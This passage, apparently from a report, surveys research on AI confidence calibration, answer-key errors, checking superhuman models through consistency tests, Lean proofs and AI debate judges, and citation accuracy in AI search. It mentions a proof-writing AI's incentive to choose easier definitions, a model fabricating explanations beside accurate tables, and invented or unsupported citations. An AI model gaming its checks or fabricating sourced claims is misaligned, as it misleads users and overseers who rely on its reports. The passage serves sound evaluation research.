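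Faulty marking exaggerates overconfidence in other tests too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and checked every answer that the grading program had marked wrong. One answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Correcting the marking errors raised the two models' measured accuracy by 3 and 4 points. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that never errs and always states 99% confidence will appear to be right only 97% of the time, and so will look overconfident.

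### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers commonly train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. Training on people's preferences may add to the problem if people like replies that sound sure.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier term from the reward:

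reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper, can still favor absurd answers even when combined with a reward for correctness. On a question where the best answer has a 50% chance of being right, an honest reply would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd reply with 0% confidence would earn zero. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an honest reply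 with probability p of being right earns p² on average. Since p² is never below zero, the model also has nothing to gain by abstaining, so it always answers and leaves the user to decide how much to rely on the answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the needed passages so that the model would often lack evidence. With the ordinary reward, the model got 63.0% right and had an ECE of 0.37. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right, and the ECE fell to 0.03. Asking the ordinarily trained model to first reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

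The gain shrank on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward, and 0.21 after training with the new one. An average error of 21 points is still large. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question in these sets, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

Wang and colleagues found that such training falls short partly because models rarely state low confidence to begin with. In the three small models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning changes a model according to the rewards its outputs receive, so if a model nearly always gives 95%, it rarely produces 40%, and training does little to make 40% more likely. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, one model's accuracy was 39% lower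 on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its confidence was only 10% lower.

Their remedy is an extra training stage before reward training, on examples with a wide range of confidence. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. With this stage added, the ECE after reward training fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence both before and after reasoning. Their improvements also carried over only partly to new sets of questions.

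### What a stated number reflects

Researchers can judge how sure a model is from its words, from the probabilities it computes for each fragment of text, or from how often its answers agree when they ask the same question several times. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that good calibration on one of these signals doesn't guarantee it on another, and users normally see only the text.

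Studies differ on how much calibration is lost between a model's internal probabilities and its stated confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that internal probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by agreement between answers, verbal expressions of confidence, and stated percentages. Calibration was also better in English than in the other languages they studied, so a test in English may overstate how well calibrated a system is in other languages. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found stated percentages slightly better calibrated than internal probabilities in the three models where they compared the two. Their models reasoned in writing before choosing an option. Once a model has written an answer in its reasoning, its internal probability of repeating that answer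 is very high, whether or not the answer is right.

Stated confidence also depends on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the chance of being wrong. The confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers, depending on the model and the wording. Agreement between repeated answers was a weaker guide to accuracy than stated confidence. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three repeat answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. These shares are rough because there were so few errors, but they fit the finding from *Humanity's First Exam* that models tend to repeat the same mistakes.

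### Acting on a probability

Calibrated confidence lets someone who can't judge an answer decide whether to act on it. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together might act only on an answer that is at least 99% likely to be right, and otherwise call a pharmacist. The same patient might accept 60% for the name of an actor. Stated confidence lets the patient set a different threshold for each question, whereas the developer must pick one threshold for both if the system decides when to abstain.

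Suppose a user needs to be at least 90% confident in an answer before accepting it, and takes the stated numbers at face value. With System B, she accepts 80 answers, of which 4 are wrong, and looks up the other 20. System A discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers, so she has to look up all 100, which is tedious but safe. System C is overconfident, so she accepts all 100 and ends up with 20 false beliefs.

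A user can check whether a system's stated confidence deserves trust without understanding the subject. Someone who knows no meteorology can check a forecaster's "70% chance of rain" by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast. Similarly, a record of a system's past answers, with its stated confidence in each and whether each proved right, can justify relying on its next answer. Such a record is a better reason for trust than a fluent explanation, because a system can also produce fluent explanations for wrong answers.

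The record needs to include many answers, especially at the highest confidence levels. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers in the top confidence band in the clean condition. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error would be more than 4 points, which is too wide to tell whether "95%" means 95% or 91%. For the patient who needs 99%, the record would have to contain about 300 answers at that level, all of them correct.

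### Where a good average misleads

A record that mixes subjects can mislead even when it is long. Suppose a system states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions, half about films and half about drug doses. It gets 98% of the film questions right and 82% of the dose questions. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But a nurse who asks it only about doses will get a wrong answer 18% of the time, not the 10% its stated confidence implies.

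Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such hidden errors in 12 models and four sets of questions. Their program learned to place questions near each other if the model's confidence was off in a similar way, then averaged the errors in each neighbourhood. They tested the result on questions the program had not seen. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the calibration error was at least 6 points higher in the worst region than overall. These regions held 41% of the test questions on average. In several families of models, calibration was more uneven in the larger models.

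The study used models without post-training and took their confidence from internal probabilities, so its figures may not apply to the confidence a finished chatbot states. One of the four sets tested predictions of which reply a person would prefer rather than factual answers. But opposite errors can cancel out in any average, whatever the source of the confidence.

A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a system to be calibrated within each of a list of groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example of such a group. The nurse would then know that "90%" is accurate on average for medical questions, but would know this for questions about doses only if doses were also on the list. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method needs no list, but it needs many marked answers to the kinds of questions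 people will ask.

Questions unlike those in the record are a harder problem. If a model is merely overconfident on them, users can learn to discount its confidence once they have some results. But *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on extremely difficult biomedical questions, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. Models were then hardly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and rescaling the numbers could not restore the difference. A user who moves from routine questions to ones this hard may still see "90%" beside an answer. Finding out how often such answers are right requires checking many answers to equally hard questions.

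## Testing answers that no person can check

A system's record of past answers is only as reliable as the answer key used to mark it, and the people who write answer keys make mistakes. If 5% of a key is wrong, a system that never errs scores about 95%, because its correct answers to those questions are marked wrong, while a person whose answers all match the key, mistakes included, scores 100%.

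### Errors in the answer key

Errors in an answer key matter more as the systems being tested improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong and a system never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the system gets 40% of the questions wrong, errors in the key account for about 12% of its recorded errors. If it gets 2% wrong, they account for about 72%.

Something close to the second case has happened in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by a leading model on six benchmarks. In 194 cases, the question or the answer key was faulty. In another 95, the grading program had rejected a correct answer, for instance because the model wrote P/(3√6) where the key had the equivalent (√6/18)P. The other 19 were real mistakes by the model.

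After the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, up from 47.3%. The new score may be somewhat too high. On this benchmark and three of the others, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they could not find questions where the model and the answer key gave the same wrong answer.

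Test designers often keep a test hard by selecting questions that strong models get wrong, as in TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience. This can accidentally raise the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and a strong model gets 10% of the other 970 wrong. Keeping only the questions the model appears to get wrong leaves 97 sound questions and about 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 24%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked for such faults in ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that are difficult for models to classify. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the recorded errors were on pictures flagged as mislabelled.

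A model can even score higher by sharing the answer key's mistakes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used statistics on which models get which questions right to detect wrong keys. The tests examined included some for reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land says this is consistent with contamination or with too much tuning to those tests.

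Some questions have no clear right answer to grade against. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a test in which a model picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. The best models scored about 95%. On the hard items, three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more when the dictionary senses were less finely divided, so the dictionary's fine distinctions probably account for part of the models' remaining measured error.

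### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to compare a model's accuracy with people's when nobody knows the true answers. The method calculates an upper bound on human accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the human upper bound, the model is more accurate.

The ceiling comes from how often people agree with each other. Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Suppose each is right with probability h, and that one being right never makes it less likely that the other is. Then both are right at least h² of the time, which gives

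average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of people)

If pairs of pharmacists agree on 81% of questions, for example, their average accuracy is at most 90%.

The floor is simpler:

model accuracy ≥ agreement between the model and the majority of people

A model that agrees with the majority is wrong whenever the majority is wrong. Its rate of agreement is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy only if, on the questions the majority gets wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake.

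Xu and colleagues applied this to a test with 10,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by five people, who decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ceiling for the average person was 90.4%, below the floor of 91.9% for SemBERT, a language model from 2020.

Xu and colleagues gave this result a confidence score of 99.99%, but they calculated it from the less strict of two ceilings, 87.9%. The stricter ceiling, 90.4%, counts each person as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which raises it when there are only five people. The 87.9% ceiling leaves out these self-comparisons, which is safe if everyone is equally accurate but otherwise only approximate. With the 90.4% ceiling, the same formula gives a confidence of about 70%.

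Even a sound result would show only that the model beats the average labeller, not an expert. A bigger worry is that the assumption behind the floor can fail when a model has learned from people. Suppose everyone gets 70% of the questions right, and the other 30% are yes-or-no questions about superstitions, each believed by 60% of people. The average person is then right 82% of the time. Pairs of people agree on 85.6% of the questions, which gives a ceiling of 92.5% for human accuracy. A model that always copies the majority of a large panel has a floor of 100%, so the method would rate it as better than people even though it is right only 70% of the time.

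Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where people had to name the most common colour or shape and the true answer was known. The assumptions held, but people who miscount shapes are making slips rather than repeating a popular belief, and the models had learned from computer-generated pictures. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers where possible. This is good advice, but it can't be followed for questions whose answers nobody knows.

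### Looking for contradictions

A tester who can't tell whether either of two answers is true may still be able to tell that they can't both be true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built tests on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, using sets of questions whose true answers must follow a known rule. For instance, Argentina can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to get through the group stage. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

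Checking answers for contradictions gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. If a tester asks separate pairs of questions and the answers contradict each other in 10% of the pairs, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher.

Chess was a natural place to start because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Turning or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions and compared its evaluation of each with its evaluation of a turned or mirrored version. The evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after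 that move it put the chance at zero. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

Random sampling misses many such failures. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large discrepancies when they replaced it with a program that evolved positions to make Leela's evaluations inconsistent. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. Testers of a very good system will therefore have to look for contradictions deliberately.

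The language models of 2023 did much worse on forecasts. GPT-4 was asked separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. In 10.9% of pairs, the two added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. In 58.8% of cases, its forecasts were also far from consistent with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A.

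Legal decisions were harder to test because lawyers often disagree about which decision is right. But a longer criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail and then granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse record.

A model that passes every consistency check may still be wrong. A system that recommends ten times the correct dose of every drug could still double the dose when a patient's weight doubles, give the same answer however a nurse words the question, and never contradict itself. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the check on opposites by giving every event and its opposite a 50% chance.

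Training a model to pass particular checks may not make it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large inconsistencies between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the Bayes' rule test had only 51 sets of questions. Still, testers should keep some checks secret.

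### Waiting for the outcome

People can't reliably grade each of Leela's moves, but they can see who won the game. Outcomes can serve as an answer key in other fields too, as later diagnoses did in the Swedish mammography trial.

Weather forecasts are especially easy to test this way because the outcome is known within days. For a hurricane, testers can measure the distance between each predicted position and the storm's true position. But official forecasters can sometimes see an AI model's predictions, so comparing their forecasts with the model's doesn't always separate human skill from AI. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters could see its model's live predictions. If the official forecasts turn out better than the model's, the model's predictions may be part of the reason.

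To compare AI with expert forecasters on politics or economics, testers can ask both for probabilities on the same day and compare their Brier scores once the events are settled. The shared date matters because whoever answers later knows more. The questions must also be about events after the model's training data ends, or it may simply remember the answers. A small lead takes many questions to confirm. If the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is 0.2 per question, an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of 0.02 requires about

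(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.02² = 784

independent questions. A hundred questions about one election wouldn't count as a hundred, because a single surprise could settle most of them.

A single probability is also hard to judge from the outcome. If a forecaster gives a storm a 20% chance of hitting a city and it hits, the forecast may still have been the best available. Only a long record of forecasts can show that, and a good record of predicting storms five days ahead is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict the climate in 50 years.

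Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail because a system predicts further crimes, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have committed them. If a city evacuates and the deaths a system predicted don't occur, the prediction may have been wrong, or the evacuation may have prevented them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be checked one step at a time, without waiting for an outcome or agreeing on an answer key. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes out every step as code, and a core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether the author is a person or an AI system, and it works even if no one understands the proof.

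In October 2026 Axiom Math completed the largest such check so far, on the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote a complete proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

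The work exposed errors in the published arguments. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. They took a different route to prove the theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the old proof was wrong but the theorem is true. A test that used the published proof as its answer key would have penalised a model for pointing out the flaw.

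Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a genuine error on the way. That number is a little uncertain because the lead author had to settle the marking of 16 of the 24.

People still have to check whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose an AI agent announces a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If its code accidentally defines "prime" as "odd", Lean will correctly accept the proof, because every even number greater than 2 is trivially the sum of two odd numbers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI systems have translated into Lean, warns that although the kernel has checked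 the code, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones.

To check the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematician only needs to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general family, and confirm that the code assumes nothing extra. This is far less work than reading all 43.1 million lines. But the definitions have to be read by somebody who understands the subject, and an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to choose definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

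Lean code therefore isn't a guarantee by itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. Xena considers the code important evidence but says that AI-written code needs some tests first, and nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. Lean itself has had a bug that could let it accept an invalid proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians, supports large-scale formalization but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

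Lean cannot check the answers to most questions people ask AI systems. It can verify that a dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but not that the formula is right for human bodies.

### AI systems as judges

Evans and colleagues proposed using AI supervisors to evaluate claims about the world. Developers would first train the supervisors to imitate careful human judges, which would make checking faster and cheaper. They would then compare several supervisors built by different companies with different methods and data, hoping that their individual biases would cancel out. To exceed human ability, developers could train each new supervisor to imitate a person helped by many copies of the previous one.

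The value of several judges depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of claims independently, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are instead on claims that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more judges that share those errors cannot bring that below 5%.

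AI judges can share errors for many reasons. Developers train them on much of the same text, which contains the same popular misconceptions, and tune them on the same benchmarks. They may also train one model on another's answers. Mistakes in training labels also reduce accuracy. When Philippov and colleagues corrected the labels in a widely used training set and retrained three older systems without changing anything else, all three improved by several points, even on tests the corrections had not touched. Judges trained on the old labels would probably have inherited some of the same mistakes.

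Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the AI systems being judged. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. Researchers hope the system defending the truth can expose the other's false claims, so that the judge only has to follow the exchange. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological topics such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. They set up the study so that about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic.

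Human judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, who argued for an assigned answer that might be false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate clearly did better than the single adviser, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 92 judges, in which case even 57.6% could be luck. Groups did better when they cast weighted votes, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

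Weaker AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges brought no significant improvement. When Carro and colleagues let panels of similar AI judges discuss a question, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of different models, the reverse happened. This supports Evans and colleagues' advice to use judges from different developers.

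Debate seems to help when a critic can see errors that the judge can't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) had one model answer a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another criticise the answer and a weaker one judge it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

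The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but the stronger ones did about 3% worse.

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed the answers to score the judges. The results are evidence that a weaker judge can sometimes recognise a truth it would otherwise have missed. The experiments did not test whether this still works when the debaters know things that no person does. In that case, a panel of AI judges could be confident and unanimous but still wrong.

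### Claims that none of these tests can settle

Some claims cannot be checked by formal proof or by waiting for an outcome. An example is "This patient would have lived if she had taken the other drug." A trial can show which drug saves more people, but nobody can observe what would have happened to this patient on the other drug. Explanations of past events, such as why an empire fell or a bank failed, pose the same difficulty. Historians may find a document that rules out one explanation, but several other consistent explanations can still fit all the surviving evidence.

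Other claims can be checked only long after people have to decide whether to act on them. A system might predict that a new material will leak after 80 years underground, or that a policy will leave people poorer in 2100. There may also be no record of similar predictions to judge them by.

More evidence might not settle questions of interpretation and value. Experts may agree on every fact about a law's effects and still disagree about whether it is fair.

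Looking for contradictions can expose some bad answers even when no person can check them, and AI critics can find weak steps in an argument. Neither method can confirm that an answer is true when every available judge might share the same mistake.

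## Citing sources that a reader can verify

People can look up many answers that they can't prove or test. When a system cites the page where it found a drug dose, a reader can check the page instead of relying on the system. She still has to trust whoever wrote the page, but if a national medicines agency wrote it, she has reasons to trust it that don't depend on the system.

Source attribution means linking a claim to an identified source that a reader can check. It can help even when the system knows far more than the reader, because checking a claim against its source usually takes less knowledge than answering the question.

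### How a citation can fail

If a system correctly says that the usual daily limit for paracetamol is 4 grams and cites a leaflet, the citation can still be faulty.

| Fault | What happened | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Nobody ever published the leaflet | Look for it |
| Unsupported claim | The leaflet exists but covers only doses for children | Read it |
| Unreliable source | The leaflet says 4 grams, but a website generated it to attract visitors | Find out who wrote it |
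| Citation added afterwards | The system answered from memory, then looked for a leaflet that agreed | Change the leaflet and see whether the answer changes |
| Omitted evidence | The leaflet is sound, but the system left out guidance that very light adults should take less | Search independently |

A reader who opens the leaflet will notice an invented source or an unsupported claim. In the Munich case about Google's AI Overviews, for example, the first source cited did not mention the publisher. Even a careful reader may miss the other faults.

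A system that answers first and then looks only for pages that agree with it can find a citation for almost any popular misconception. If the source does support the claim, adding it afterwards may do no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true. Testers can detect citations added this way by editing the source. If they change "4 grams" to "3 grams" in a leaflet and the system still answers 4 and cites the leaflet, the leaflet played no part in the answer.

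The "Clean Scores" audit required models to list the files behind each answer. In it, Sánchez calls the link from a claim to its evidence a "receipt", which shows what an answer is based on but not why the model gave it. Sánchez wants a receipt for every claim, not just for the whole answer, and describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 fabricated claims. In such cases, a model can mix accurate tables of numbers with made-up explanations, and a reader who checked a few of the numbers would trust the explanations more than they deserved.

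Omitted evidence is the hardest fault to notice. Suppose researchers run 40 trials of a useless drug, and each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. About two of the trials will show a benefit. If an AI system cites only those two and describes them accurately, a reader who checks its sources will find nothing wrong.

### Citation precision and recall

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) defined when a statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Roughly, a statement passes if a typical listener would agree with it when it begins with "According to this source". The listener also has to understand the statement, so "It's 4 grams" can't be judged without the question it answers. Because the typical listener is hypothetical, testers use human raters or, increasingly, another model.

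The definition doesn't require the source to be right. "The Earth is flat" is attributable to a website that says so.

To score a whole answer, testers commonly use two measures:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Here is an invented answer with five statements and six citations.

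| Statement | Citations | Citations that help | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, which supports it | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Two, each covering half of it | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | One, on another subject | 0 | No |
| 4 | Two, one sufficient and one irrelevant | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | None | 0 | No |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Testers need both numbers because if the system had cited only its source for statement 1, its precision would be 100% but its recall would be 20%. A system that copied every sentence from a single bad website and cited it each time would score 100% on both.

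*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) tested four search engines that wrote their own answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so readers could not judge the citations by the quality of the writing.

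### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (2026) tests newer models on harder questions. It has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each with two follow-up questions. The models have to cite sources in the text for their factual claims.

In each of law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 starting questions and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field. A judging program based on GPT-5-mini searched the web for evidence on each claim, downloaded full texts, including PDFs, and compared the claim with the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A claim failed if its reference couldn't be verified or if the source's content didn't support it. In coding, a whole answer failed if it contained an invented installation step, import or function call.

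The paper calls the share of failures a hallucination rate, but this rate isn't comparable with the one from AA-Omniscience because a true claim with a bad citation counts as a failure here. GPT-5.2 had its reasoning mode on for the results below.

| Field | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
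| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by a little under a third. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine. Search made no difference to GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal cases, and Claude did slightly worse at coding with search than without it.

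The results for research questions also show the kind of error that search removes. *HalluHard* reports how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting those failures from the total errors leaves the claims whose reference was sound but did not support them.

| Model | Reference failed | Sound reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
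| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 rarely gave a bad reference, but it attached unsupported claims to good references about as often as it did without search. This arguably leaves a hurried reader worse off, because she can catch an invented paper just by looking for it, but may be reassured by a real paper with a working link unless she reads it.

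This was partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude also cited encyclopaedias more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to summarise but further from the original evidence.

These percentages are rough. Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims from ten answers, and the judging program's decisions matched theirs on 97% of the references but only 87.9% of the content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The questions were also deliberately difficult and both models date from late 2025, so the best models of late 2026 probably fail less often on everyday questions.

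Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared later in the same conversation, probably because the model bases later answers partly on its own earlier text. Someone who wants a second opinion is therefore better off starting a new conversation.

A separate experiment compared invented papers and artworks with real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to make something up about the real items than about the invented ones, where they abstained more often. So a user who tests a chatbot by asking about a paper that doesn't exist may overestimate its reliability.

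### News and search assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the questions, and their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

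The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%, so at least 11% of the answers had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem.

The overall figure of 31% describes none of the four assistants well, because Google's Gemini accounted for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. If the four answered equally many questions, the other three averaged about 17%.

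DW, the German international broadcaster, took part and reports that an assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. A reader who opened an article from before the change would have found support for that answer, so a news citation needs a date as well as a link.

ASIS International reports that the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The 37% figure appears to cover only the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall figure was 45%.

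The judges worked for the broadcasters whose reporting was at stake, so they may have been stricter about attribution than an ordinary reader. The study also had no human baseline, and Hanson and Sandberg asked about the same omission in studies of AI search.

In a March 2025 test, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools short excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools still got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong, and 154 of the 200 links from Grok 3 led to error pages. For this narrow task, at least, users would have been better off with Google. The tools have changed so much since then that the figures are only of historical interest.

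More recent evidence is thinner. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) summarises two audits from September. One, by Haus Research, checked 1,826 citations behind claims about 210 technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page either would not open or contained none of the figures in the claim. That percentage combines two faults of different seriousness, because a page that fails to open for an auditor may still exist. The check was also lenient in one respect, since a page could pass with the right number in the wrong context.

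In the other audit, Trellner Research examined the quality of the sources and found a network of linked websites with 215,128 machine-generated "best software" pages aimed at AI search engines. The network had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. Such pages can fully support a claim because someone generated them to be cited. The incentive to produce them grows as more people rely on AI search.

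### Invented cases in court

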